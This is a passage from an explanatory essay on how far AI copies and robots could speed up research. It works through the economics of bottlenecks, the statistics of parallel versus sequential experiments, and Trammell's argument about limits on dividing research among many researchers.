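By this calculation, if more than half of the human work in a field is manual, even millions of brilliant AI copies in a data centre could not make research ten times as fast. They might if robots did the manual work. Jones and Tonetti found a similar effect in past economic growth. They estimate that if machines had improved as they did after 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth.

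But the 225-fold figure also assumes infinitely capable accelerators, microscopes and buildings. It is more realistic to assume that AI and robots would make all human research work, and half of everything else, effectively free and instant. The remaining equipment and materials would account for a sixth of today's spending. In Benjamin Jones's model, progress would then be six times as fast if laboratories had only the apparatus they already owned, and 36 times as fast if they could spend the savings on six times as much apparatus at today's prices. Premise 4 accounts for the difference between these two results.

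These figures are less certain than they look. The estimate of how strong the bottlenecks are comes from an earlier study of research teams, which compared different combinations of people, not combinations of people and machines. The model also measures progress per dollar, so waiting time barely affects its results. Running a pump for 12 days costs little more than the electricity, but it takes up 40% of the original cycle. A field could have plenty of cheap apparatus and still progress slowly because each test takes so long.

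Past examples support the idea that speeding up one task may do little for a whole field. Benjamin Jones notes that his computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced nearly as much. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, made one part of drug research vastly faster, but not drug development as a whole. In both cases, people still had to do most of the other work. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers can quickly process large tables of numbers, but people still decide which tables to use and which hypotheses to test. Superintelligent AI would make those decisions too, so these examples are weaker evidence about the world of *AI 2027* than about today's.

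A lack of information may also slow research. Trammell and Korinek suggest that researchers may need information that comes only from real economic activity, so even a huge number of virtual Einsteins would eventually run short of it. For example, a pump maker learns about seals from thousands of customers whose water may be sandy, salty or unusually hot. Robots could install more pumps in such places, but AI copies would still have to wait for the pumps to fail.

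### Moving labour to the scarcest input

One objection is that AI would identify the scarce input and focus on it. Coey (2026) makes this point in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responding to Jones and Tonetti's model, in which a single stock of ideas improves productivity across all tasks. He argues that in practice companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the tasks that held them back. If fuel developers lacked reactor space, for example, AI copies might send robots to build another reactor or look for a test that needed less space.

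Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects robots to match a typical person at general work by around the end of the decade, after which the remaining weak links would mostly be things like energy rather than human labour. Jones and Tonetti think some jobs, such as rewiring a renovated building, will probably need people for at least several decades. The disagreement matters for laboratories because a robot that couldn't rewire a building would also struggle to build a test rig. *AI 2027* assumes that robots can match human dexterity at most types of movement, which largely settles the disagreement in Bayesian Investor's favour.

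Coey doesn't estimate how long it would take to remove a bottleneck, and the time would vary widely. AI copies could switch to a new problem at once, and robots could do so after a software update and a journey. Arranging to run an existing wind tunnel at night might take a few weeks. New apparatus takes much longer. As a rough guide, ordinary factories take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere.

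The speculative fivefold speed-up from *AI 2027* would shorten six to nine months to five to eight weeks, and the four years that the wartime rubber industry needed to about ten months. Complex apparatus might not speed up as much. Building a reactor includes waiting for concrete to harden and testing safety systems, so Amdahl's law applies to the construction as well. The reactor might also need a special steel or a large pump that only a few suppliers could make, and the robots would have to expand those suppliers first.

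Even a short delay can use up much of the gain. Suppose a fuel project needs 120 tests, and the only suitable reactor can do 30 a year, so the project takes four years. The laboratory decides to build three more reactors, which would quadruple its capacity.

| Time to build three more reactors | Tests done meanwhile | Total time for the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never built | – | 4 years | 1 |
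| 2 years | 60 | 2 years 6 months | 1.6 |
| About 5 months | 12 | About 1 year 4 months | 3.1 |
| Already built | – | 1 year | 4 |

Two years would be fast for a reactor, so the second row is already generous. Later projects would get the full benefit of the new reactors from the start, so the delay matters less the longer the robots keep working. But all these speed-ups assume that the four reactors can run different tests at the same time, which they can't if each fuel sample depends on the results from the one before.

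## Running experiments at the same time and running them in sequence

Few projects are like one in which every fuel sample depends on the one before. Engineers can usually run at least some trials at the same time, and the value of a million robots depends on how much engineers can learn from those trials.

### The best of many trials

In the simplest case, engineers test many unrelated designs in one round and keep the best. Suppose a pump maker has a huge stock of impeller shapes whose efficiencies are normally distributed, with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The table shows the efficiency the maker can expect from the best shape tested.

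| Impellers tested | Best result, in standard deviations above the mean | Efficiency of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 74.6% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 77.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 79.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 84.6% |

The best of ten impellers beats the average by 4.6 points. The best of a million beats it by 14.6 points, about three times as much for 100,000 times as many trials. For large numbers of trials *N*, the expected margin over the average, in standard deviations, grows roughly as √(2 ln *N*). The formula gives somewhat high figures, such as 5.3 instead of 4.9 for a million trials, but it describes the growth well. To increase the margin by about 40%, the maker has to square the number of trials.

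Later trials add less because they have to beat a better record. Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves that after *K* independent trials, the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1/*K*, whatever the distribution. The tenth trial has about a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the ten-thousandth about one in 10,000. The boldest version of premise 6 needs the ten-thousandth experiment to help as much as the tenth. With independent trials, that can happen only if late improvements are far bigger than early ones.

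Their size depends on the upper tail of the distribution, which describes rare, very good results. In a Pareto distribution, which has a heavy tail, the chance of exceeding a value *x* falls only as *x*^(−*a*), where *a* is the exponent, and the expected best of *N* trials grows as *N*^(1/*a*). The next table compares 100 trials with 10,000.

| Distribution | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Ratio |
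|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 1.01 |
| Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | 2.5 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Exponential (multiples of the mean) | 5.2 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| Pareto, exponent 3 (multiples of the lowest value) | 6.3 | 29 | 4.6 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 (multiples of the lowest value) | 18 | 177 | 10 |

New records are equally rare in every row, but in the Pareto rows a new record tends to beat the old one by a fixed percentage, which partly makes up for the rarity. As the exponent approaches one, the gain becomes nearly proportional to the number of trials.

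### Which tail engineers face

Physical measures such as efficiency usually have ceilings, so their tails are thin. The money an invention earns has a much heavier tail. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations earn between 48% and 93% of the profits in the samples economists have studied. The payoffs come closest to a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the payoff follows a bell curve. Its tail is heavier than that of an exponential distribution and lighter than that of a Pareto distribution.

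Scherer simulated research as blind throws at a dartboard with 100 lognormal payoffs. The average payoff was about $7,000, but the largest on each board ranged from $58,000 to over $1 million. When a throw cost $4,000 or less, it paid to throw at least 100 darts, even though about 36 of 100 hit a payoff that an earlier dart had won. At $8,000 per throw, about 20 darts gave the best results. Many more trials would therefore be worth running if robots made them cheaper.

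But profits can have a heavy tail even if performance doesn't. A rubber that lasts only slightly longer than its rivals may earn a fortune if it is the first to survive in hot seawater. In such cases, mass trials could make their owners very rich while improving the rubber only a little.

Growth economists have argued about the same tails. In a 1997 model by Samuel Kortum, ideas are draws from a distribution, and people use only the best one. Constant percentage growth in the number of draws produces constant percentage growth in productivity only if the distribution has a Pareto tail. With a Pareto exponent of 2, a one-off hundredfold increase in draws would multiply productivity by ten.

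Charles Jones found that thin tails are enough for steady growth if ideas are combinations of ingredients. With *N* ingredients there are 2^*N* possible recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number. If the quality of recipes follows an exponential distribution, the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients researchers have explored. Jones points to evidence that the numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers produced each year have risen substantially. In Kortum's model, a constant flow of valuable ideas would have been enough for steady growth, so the rise suggests that typical ideas are small and tails are thin. Patent counts also depend on the law and on companies' legal tactics, so this is rather indirect evidence about impellers or fuel.

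In Jones's model, robots seem to help little when they have to test recipes one by one, because a hundredfold increase in trials is only enough to cover every combination of fewer than seven extra ingredients. Jones retells a story in which the economist George Akerlof objected that most combinations are like "chicken ice cream". AI copies that can reject such recipes without making them could save more trials than the robots can add.

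### When more trials bring a proportional speed-up

So far the question has been how good a result *N* trials will produce. The benefit of more trials looks different when the question is how long it takes to reach a fixed goal. In the pump maker's stock, only about one impeller in a million reaches 84.3%. If the maker tests ten at random in each round, finding one that good takes 100,000 rounds on average. If it tests 100,000 in each round, the average falls to between ten and eleven rounds. Running ten thousand times as many trials per round therefore reaches the goal about 9,500 times as fast.

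The strong conclusion about robots depends on almost exactly this. It holds only until each round is big enough to contain a success. After that, adding trials to a round saves no more time. It also requires that engineers learn nothing from failures about where to look next. This is true of some searches, such as when chemists screen unrelated substances for an effect nobody can predict. An impeller designer wouldn't search this way, because the best shapes in one batch suggest what to try in the next.

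### Building on the last winner

Suppose the designers test ten impellers, make ten variations of the best one, test those, and repeat. If each new batch varies as widely as the first and the gains add up, each round improves the design by about 1.54 standard deviations, and 20 rounds improve it by about 31. Testing the same number of impellers, 200, in a single round would improve it by only about 2.7. Even four rounds, with 40 impellers in total, would improve it more than testing a million impellers at once.

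The next table shows what robots could add to this kind of search. It keeps the goal at about 31 standard deviations and changes the number of trials in each round. In the first row, the designers test one variation at a time and go back to the old design whenever the new one is worse.

| Trials in each round | Average gain per round | Rounds needed | Total trials | Speed-up over ten per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
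| 1 | 0.4 | 77 | 77 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 20 | 200 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 13 | 1,300 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 8 | 80,000 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 7 | 7,000,000 | 2.9 |

Increasing throughput a thousandfold, from ten trials a round to 10,000, makes the project two and a half times as fast. The first few parallel trials are by far the most useful, since going from one trial a round to ten makes the project nearly four times as fast. Running one trial at a time uses the fewest impellers, so a workshop with little money and plenty of time might still prefer it.

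These assumptions cannot hold for the pump, because a gain of 31 standard deviations would raise its efficiency from 70% to about 162%. Real improvements get smaller as a design approaches its physical limits. If each batch's spread is a fifth smaller than the previous batch's, 20 rounds of ten gain 7.6 standard deviations and the pump reaches about 93%, compared with 78% for 200 impellers in one round. If the spread halves each time, the 20 rounds reach only 79%, one percentage point more than the single round, and take 20 times as long.

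Heavy tails also reduce the advantage of running experiments in sequence. With a Pareto distribution of exponent 2, and gains measured from the average design, 20 rounds of ten experiments achieve about three times as much as one round of 200, compared with 11 times as much under a normal distribution.

Building on the winner can also make designers miss a better design, because small changes to a good impeller may never lead to a completely different shape that would have been better. A large first round helps because it lets designers compare many different starting points before committing to one. Measurement error can also reduce the gain. If random error is as large as the real differences between impellers, the apparent winner of each round is often just lucky, and the true gain falls by about 30%. Robots can reduce this loss by repeating each test. Sixteen repeats cut the random error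 to a quarter and the loss to about 3%.

### Trading rounds for prototypes

Some design problems consist of a series of choices. Suppose designing a new pump involves ten choices, such as the impeller shape, the gap and the seal, and each has three options. That allows 3^10, or 59,049, different pumps. The number engineers have to build depends on how the choices affect one another.

If the choices don't interact, the engineers can settle them one at a time in ten rounds. They can also settle them all in a single round by testing one reference pump and two variations for each choice. That takes only 21 pumps, so robots are hardly necessary.

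If the best gap depends on the impeller, and the best seal depends on both, the engineers can still settle the choices in order. They test three pumps in each of ten rounds, or 30 pumps in total. To settle two choices in one round, they have to build all nine combinations. Each further choice they add to a round removes one round from the project but triples the number of pumps in that round.

| Rounds | Choices settled per round | Pumps built in total |
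|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 30 |
| 5 | 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | 135 |
| 2 | 5 | 486 |
| 1 | 10 | 59,049 |

Cutting the number of rounds from ten to five takes only 15 more pumps, but cutting it from two to one takes more than 58,000 more. If all 600,000 robots in the base case built one pump each, they could settle 12 three-way choices in a round, because those choices have 3^12, or 531,441, combinations. A project with 120 such choices would then take ten rounds instead of 120. The engineers would build about 177,000 times as many pumps per round to finish 12 times as fast.

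Even this speed-up depends on knowing the options beforehand. If the engineers think of the third seal only after seeing how the first two failed, they couldn't have tested it in an earlier round.

When every choice affects every other, the engineers may have to test most of the 59,049 combinations however they schedule the tests. In the model in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999), the expected cost of testing grows more slowly than the number of parts if the parts are independent, in proportion to it if each part depends on earlier ones, and exponentially if every part affects every other. The paper gives the example of a door with three possible closing mechanisms and two possible locks. Engineers need five tests if they can test the mechanism and lock separately, and six if they can't. For ten parts with three options each, the numbers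 are 30 and 59,049.

Loch and colleagues also use an example from Herbert Simon. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief would have to try about half of the 100^10 combinations on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs only about 500 tries. A hundred thieves with identical faulty safes could find the combination in one round by setting all ten dials to 0 on the first safe, all ten to 1 on the second and so on, and noting which dials click. Without the click, even a million robots would make almost no difference. In engineering, the equivalent of the click is a sensor that shows which parts of a prototype work, rather than only whether the whole prototype does.

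### What theory proves about the number of rounds

Computer scientists have studied how many rounds a search needs when each round can include a huge number of trials. The results vary greatly by type of problem.

Comparing a fixed list of options takes very few rounds. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem. For example, a water company might have to fit a million seals, choosing among several rubbers whose performance varies from seal to seal. Its "regret" is the total performance it loses by not using the best rubber every time. In the batched version, the company gets results only at the end of each batch.

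Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, analyse a simple method. The company tests all the remaining rubbers equally often in each batch, then drops those that are clearly worse than the leader. In the last batch it uses only the one with the best average. For *M* batches and *T* trials, the worst-case regret grows as *T* to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−*M*)), if one ignores logarithmic factors and the number of options. The results for a million seals are:

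| Batches | Approximate regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| A result after every seal | 1,000 |

With a single batch, the company has to choose without seeing any results. Looking at the results once removes most of the loss, and looking three times brings the company close to what it could achieve by learning from every seal. Gao and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better with the same number of batches, even if it adjusts batch sizes along the way.

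The company needs somewhat more rounds if it wants to exploit large differences between rubbers as quickly as possible. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) proves that a number of batches proportional to the logarithm of the number of trials, *T*, is then enough to keep the expected regret within a constant factor of what fully sequential testing would achieve. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so a million trials could mean a few dozen batches, still far fewer than the million rounds of fully sequential testing.

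Engineers often tune continuous settings such as temperature or pressure instead of choosing from a list. Bayesian optimization, which many self-driving laboratories use, fits a statistical model to the results so far and looks for settings that are promising or poorly understood. When it picks a batch of trials to run at the same time, it has to account for the trials already in the batch, or it might choose nearly the same setting a hundred times. *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Desautels, Krause and Burdick, 2012) gives a method for choosing such batches, proves guarantees for it and tests it on two real applications. *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches* (2021) gives an algorithm designed for few batches and proves how much any method must lose with a given number of them.

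Parallel tuning works because the result at one set of values helps predict the results at nearby values. With two settings to tune, 10,000 trials can cover a grid of 100 by 100 in one round. With 20 settings, trying every combination of just two values per setting would take 2^20 trials, or about a million. The robots can cover only a small part of the possibilities with 10,000 trials, so the engineers need results from one round to decide where to concentrate the next.

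Another group of problems involves choosing a good set, such as a set of locations for leak sensors in a water network. Each extra sensor usually helps less than the one before, because the others already cover part of its area. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. *Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Dey and Kuhnle, 2021) gives a method for choosing a set of limited size that guarantees nearly 63% of the best possible value, provided that an extra sensor never does harm. The number of rounds it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. *Unconstrained Submodular Maximization with Constant Adaptive Complexity* (Chen, Feldman and Karbasi, 2018) covers a related problem in which the set can be any size and additions can do harm. Its method guarantees nearly half the best value in a number of rounds that doesn't depend on the size of the problem.

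Both guarantees fall short of the best answer. *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization* (Li and Liu, 2020) proves that the number of rounds must grow steeply as the guarantee approaches the 63% limit. A robot laboratory might therefore find a good arrangement of sensors in a few rounds and then need many more to improve it slightly.

Parallel trials help much less with some problems, such as finding the set with the lowest value of a submodular function. Chakrabarty, Chen and Khanna (2021), in *A Polynomial Lower Bound on the Number of Rounds*, prove that any method, even a randomized one, needs at least about *N*^(1/3) rounds for *N* elements if the number of trials grows no faster than some power of *N*. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is about 100 rounds for a million elements. Even with almost exponentially many trials, the number of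 rounds needed still grows as a power of *N*. The true requirement may be higher, since every practical method they knew of needed at least *N* rounds.

A convex function looks easy to search because it is shaped like a bowl with no false valleys, so every step downhill leads towards the bottom. Perhaps more surprisingly, then, *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018) shows that parallel trials don't generally speed up the search if the bowl has sharp creases. In a bowl with thousands of dimensions, for example, each measurement might show only the nearby slope, and the next crease would stay hidden until the search reached it. Exceptions include some functions that are sums of simpler ones, and cases where the number of trials can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

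These lower bounds describe the hardest problems of each type. Designing a real pump may be far easier, and its designers know some physics, whereas the algorithms in these proofs learn only from trial results. The bounds still rule out the general claim that enough robots can replace any sequence of experiments. They also suggest that superintelligent AI might help most by developing theory, since a good theory of how pumps leak could reveal the next crease without a trial.

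### Choosing between speed and economy

Managers of research projects have long faced this trade-off. In the Second World War, the American atomic bomb project began with five methods of producing bomb material because nobody knew which would work. Their ranking by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943, according to Scherer, and four methods continued into production. Thomas Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for lamp filaments.

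*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) concluded that the American air force should use parallel projects when it wanted a large technical advance, when it was very unsure which design was best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. Scherer retells an example from Nelson's later work. A prototype fighter plane costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The prototype has a 40% chance of turning out well, in which case finishing the plane takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months.

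With one prototype, the project takes an average of 58 months and costs an average of $90 million. Building two in parallel reduces these averages to 50.8 months and $88 million, so the second prototype saves more than it costs. Five would reduce the average time to about 42 months but raise the average cost to about $104 million. No number of prototypes can bring the time below 40 months, because even a good design needs 20 months for the prototype and another 20 to finish, so the largest possible speed-up is a factor of 1.45.

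Scherer pointed out that Nelson had omitted the option of trying prototypes one after another. Suppose the air force drops a bad design and starts again, but builds at most three prototypes and finishes the third whatever its test shows. The average cost then falls to $80.4 million, but the time rises to 65.7 months. Scherer also studied projects where each trial has only a 1% chance of success and one success is enough. Spreading the trials over two periods was much more profitable than running them all at once, because a success in the first period made the second period's trials unnecessary. Adding a third or fourth period added little profit.

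In one of his examples, with trials at $1,000 each, the most profitable one-year plan used 108 trials and had a 66% chance of success. A four-year plan allowed up to 264 trials, had a 93% chance of success and took 1.92 years on average. If robots made trials almost free, the owner could run 500 in the first year, with a better than 99% chance of success, and finish nearly a year sooner than the four-year plan's average.

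Loch and colleagues give a formula for how many rounds to plan. In their model, exactly one of *N* candidates is right, and a test shows whether a candidate is the right one. Each test costs *c*, and the delay from one round costs *d*. The formula is:

*n* = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2*cN*/*d*)

The manager drops any fraction from *n* and plans *n* − 1 rounds, with a minimum of one, testing the most likely candidates first. Suppose there are 100 equally likely rubbers for a seal, and a round's delay costs as much as ten tests. Then *n* is 5, and the best plan is to test 40, 30, 20 and 10 rubbers in four successive rounds, stopping when the right one is found. This takes two rounds on average. If robots make each test ten times cheaper and the cost of delay stays the same, *n* falls to 2 and the best plan is to test all 100 at once, which takes one round instead of an average of two.

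By the same formula, faster tests can have the opposite effect. When results arrive quickly, each extra round adds little delay, so it is better to run more, smaller rounds and learn between them. Loch and colleagues give the example of car makers, who replaced slow physical prototypes with computer simulations. If AI copies could simulate pumps accurately, they might therefore run fewer physical trials at once than they had robots for.

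In their 1999 draft, Loch and colleagues found that unreliable tests, which sometimes give the wrong answer, made parallel testing more attractive, because engineers learned less from each round and needed more rounds. The abstract of the 2001 published version states the opposite. There are reasons for both conclusions, since an unreliable test is also worth less whether engineers run it alone or in a batch. The effect of unreliable tests on the best schedule therefore seems to depend on the details of the model.

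### Which engineering problems gain most

Screening gains a great deal from testing many candidates at once. A chemist looking for a catalyst can often list thousands of candidates before testing any of them, and one failure may reveal little about the rest. Loch and colleagues describe how new methods of making and testing compounds took drug companies from five or ten compounds per round to hundreds or thousands. Robots could extend this approach to materials that now need too much manual work, such as alloys that someone has to melt, cut and polish.

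Running experiments at the same time also helps with tuning a design whose form is already settled, though the benefit runs out sooner. An impeller with three adjustable dimensions needs only a few rounds of testing if each round includes hundreds of variations. One with 50 interacting dimensions needs more rounds, unless a simulation can show which dimensions matter.

Running many tests at once also works well for finding rare random faults. Suppose a pump jams on average once in 100,000 hours of running because of a piece of grit. A single pump would have to run for about 34 years to give engineers a 95% chance of seeing it jam. A thousand pumps would need 300 hours, or 12 and a half days. The test is a thousand times faster because each pump is equally likely to jam in any hour, however long it has been running. The speed-up would disappear if pumps jammed only after years of wear, since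 none of the thousand would be old enough.

Integrated systems gain much less from parallel testing when one fault hides the next. A new rocket engine might have 12 unknown faults, each of which stops the test before the next can appear. A thousand identical engines would all stop at the first fault. But the engineers could try many different repairs at once. If each repair has a one in three chance of working and they try one per round, the engine needs 36 rounds on average. If they try a hundred different repairs per round, it almost certainly needs only 12. At two months per round, the project takes two years instead of six, and more robots can't shorten it further.

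To do better, the engineers need to find faults out of order. They can test the fuel pump, valves and combustion chamber separately, so that a fault in one doesn't hide faults in the others. If each of the three parts has four of the 12 faults, and no fault involves more than one part, the number of rounds falls from 12 to four. AI copies could also predict some of the faults and repair them before the first test. But Loch and colleagues warn that separate testing loses much of its advantage if even one function depends on every part. An engine's vibration is such a function. Almost any repair can change it, and the engineers can measure it properly only by running the complete engine.

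## How well research divides among many AI copies

Trying a hundred repairs at once on a faulty rocket engine helps only if the repairs differ. If a hundred AI copies study the fault and 60 of them suggest the same stronger bolt, the robots have at most 41 repairs to test. Premise 6, that progress rises with the number of experiments, therefore depends partly on how well the copies divide the work, avoid repeating it and combine the results.

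### The exponent in growth models

Economists allow for this kind of loss when they model technological progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a common formula:

*g* = α *S*^λ *A*^(−β)

Here *g* is the growth rate of technology, *S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and the exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, some researchers duplicate each other's work, so economists call it the "stepping on toes" parameter.

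| Increase in researchers | Increase in progress at λ = 0.75 | Increase in progress at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 178 times | 32 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 32,000 times | 1,000 times |

Using more researchers to finish a project sooner also takes more total labour. If λ is 0.75, a thousand researchers finish a project 178 times as fast as one, so they work 5.6 times as many hours in total. If λ is 0.5, they work 32 times as many. The table gives only the initial increase, because further progress gets harder as technology advances, an effect represented by β.

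The exponent applies to the number of researchers, not to how fast each one thinks. A company that could run 1,000 copies at human speed might instead run five at 200 times human speed, the pace of Agent-5. If the formula holds, those five would think through a problem about 670 times as fast as one person at a λ of 0.75, and about 450 times as fast at 0.5. A low λ is therefore a reason to run fewer, faster copies. The company can't make the same trade with robots, because their arms move at ordinary speed.

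### Why the estimates are weak

Forecasters use very different values of λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets it at 0.75. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam says that Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes an illustrative model in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. He also describes a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, which assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. That implies a λ of about 1.4, so extra researchers would help one another more than they got in the way.

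λ is hard to infer from past growth because different pairs of λ and β fit the same history. If the number of researchers grows by *n* per cent a year for long enough, technology in this model grows by λ*n*/β per cent a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes *n* as 4, close to its estimate for 1930 to 2015, and β as 2.4. With λ at 0.75, technology then grows by 1.25% a year. But a λ of 0.5 and a β of 1.6 also give 1.25%. A thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up progress 178 times if λ is 0.75, but only 32 times if it is 0.5. To tell which pair is right, economists would need a sudden, large change in the number of researchers while everything else stayed the same.

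Estimates for AI research are weaker still. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that good figures for the returns to research effort at the frontier are hard to get. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) combines human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into a single measure of effort so that it can use historical data on people. This method works only if AI copies face the same diminishing returns as people.

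Estimates of λ based on research spending could be too low for AI. When a field grows quickly, salaries rise and employers hire less able people, so each extra dollar buys less progress even if nobody duplicates work, but the thousandth copy of an AI model is as able as the first. However, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might do the most divisible tasks first. The remaining tasks would be harder to share out, so λ would fall as the population grew.

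### Trammell's ceiling

With any fixed λ above zero, adding enough researchers can speed up progress without limit. At a λ of 0.75, about two million times as many engineers would do a year's work in ten minutes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that this is implausible. The paper gives the example of a team trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds.

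A second identical factory doubles robot output, but a second team that draws the same blueprint as the first adds no useful design. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can work on different tasks at the same time and then combine the results. Trammell calls the tools and methods that make this possible "parallelization technology". In a robot factory, it might be a simulator accurate enough for many teams to test changes to the production line at once. Another example, from Trammell, is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) on one project.

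In Trammell's account, the scarcer of two things limits effective research. Put as a formula:

*E* = min(*R*, *P*)

*R* is the raw supply of researchers and equipment, *P* is the most that current parallelization technology can use, and *E* is effective research. If a factory's tools can keep at most 1,000 engineers usefully busy, going from 100 engineers to 1,000 multiplies *E* by ten, but going from 1,000 to a million adds nothing until the tools improve.

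Robots mostly add to *R*. In the pump project, *P* would rise if the engineers had a good simulation of leaks, or sensors that showed which part of a prototype had failed. Trammell doesn't think the ceiling is permanent, since better tools, including better robots, might later make rebuilding a factory much faster. He thinks parallelization technology has usually kept pace, so a shortage of researchers has mattered more. Automation could change this by increasing the number of researchers far faster than before.

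Trammell identifies two bottlenecks in AI research, and both have counterparts in engineering. Some computations have to wait for earlier ones, just as a seal test has to wait for the impeller. Researchers also have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and agree on what to try next.

### Three paths after automation

Trammell considers what happens when better technology also supplies more researchers. For example, better algorithms could let the same chips run more AI copies. In the usual models, progress explodes if this feedback is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If there is a ceiling on how much adding researchers can speed up progress, the outcome also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves.

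An example with invented numbers shows the three cases. Suppose each doubling of technology makes the next one need twice as much effective research but supplies four times as many research inputs. Suppose also that the first doubling after automation takes a year.

| Rise in parallelization technology with each doubling | Length of successive doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
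| Four times or more | 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on | 2 years |
| Three times | 1, 2/3, 4/9 and so on | 2.9 years |
| Two times | 1, 1, 1 and so on | 10 years |

In the first row, parallelization technology keeps up with research inputs, so the usual prediction of an explosion still holds. In the next row, it grows more slowly than the inputs but faster than the difficulty of research, so the explosion comes more slowly. In the last row, it only keeps up with the rising difficulty, so progress continues at a steady rate. That rate could still be high. If a doubling took five years before automation, technology would advance five times as fast afterward. If parallelization technology didn't improve at all, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before.

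Trammell doesn't say which case is most likely, and he stresses that the bottleneck might not delay an explosion at all. He considers the bottleneck important and says hardly anyone has studied it. He also points out that AI could speed up research in other ways, such as by choosing better experiments.

One reader replied that the argument applies only to technological progress, because robots that build robots could make the economy grow explosively even if their designs stayed the same. The reader also expected AI copies with better memory, able to share their internal states directly, to overcome most of the coordination problem. The main limit would then be the number of steps that must happen one after another, so the pump would still need its five rounds.

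Another response is that coordination will improve because companies have strong reasons to work on it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that as AI systems take on longer tasks, the benefits of dividing those tasks among agents will grow large enough that developers will train them to do it. OpenAI already trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. The ceiling will therefore probably rise, but the three cases differ in how fast.

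### What is different about copies

AI copies have some large advantages over human teams because they start with the same knowledge and can share code, experiment logs and results without years of training. If one copy works out how to align a pump shaft, a thousand others could have its notes within minutes. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together when machines replace people. After that, that number would again rise only as fast as the tools improved.

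Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He doesn't measure how alike the copies are. But he thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are easier to alter than brains.

Even a weak correlation between copies' errors limits how much accuracy they gain by combining their estimates. Suppose *N* copies estimate how long a seal will last and the engineers take the average. If the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ, the average is only as accurate as the average of *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are equivalent to 9.9 independent estimates, and a million are equivalent to ten.

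Correlation does less harm when the copies propose designs for robots to test, because only one design has to be good. If the designs' qualities follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, the best design beats the average by about 30% less than if they were independent, however many designs there are. Tests also correct mistakes that all the copies share, such as expecting a seal to hold when it leaks, so the greater danger is that no copy thinks of the right design.

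*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) gives some indication of how often copies fail together. In one test, the language model Qwen3.5-122B tried each question up to eight separate times. The questions came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online.

| Attempts | At least one is right | Majority vote is right | An AI agent's combined answer is right |
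|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | – | – |
| 2 | 50% | 41% | 49% |
| 4 | 60% | 46% | 56% |
| 8 | 67% | 47% | 63% |

If the attempts had been independent and the questions equally hard, at least one of eight would have been right 98% of the time. The actual figure was 67%, about what two independent attempts would achieve. Some of the shortfall probably comes from questions that any model would find hard, rather than from shared bias.

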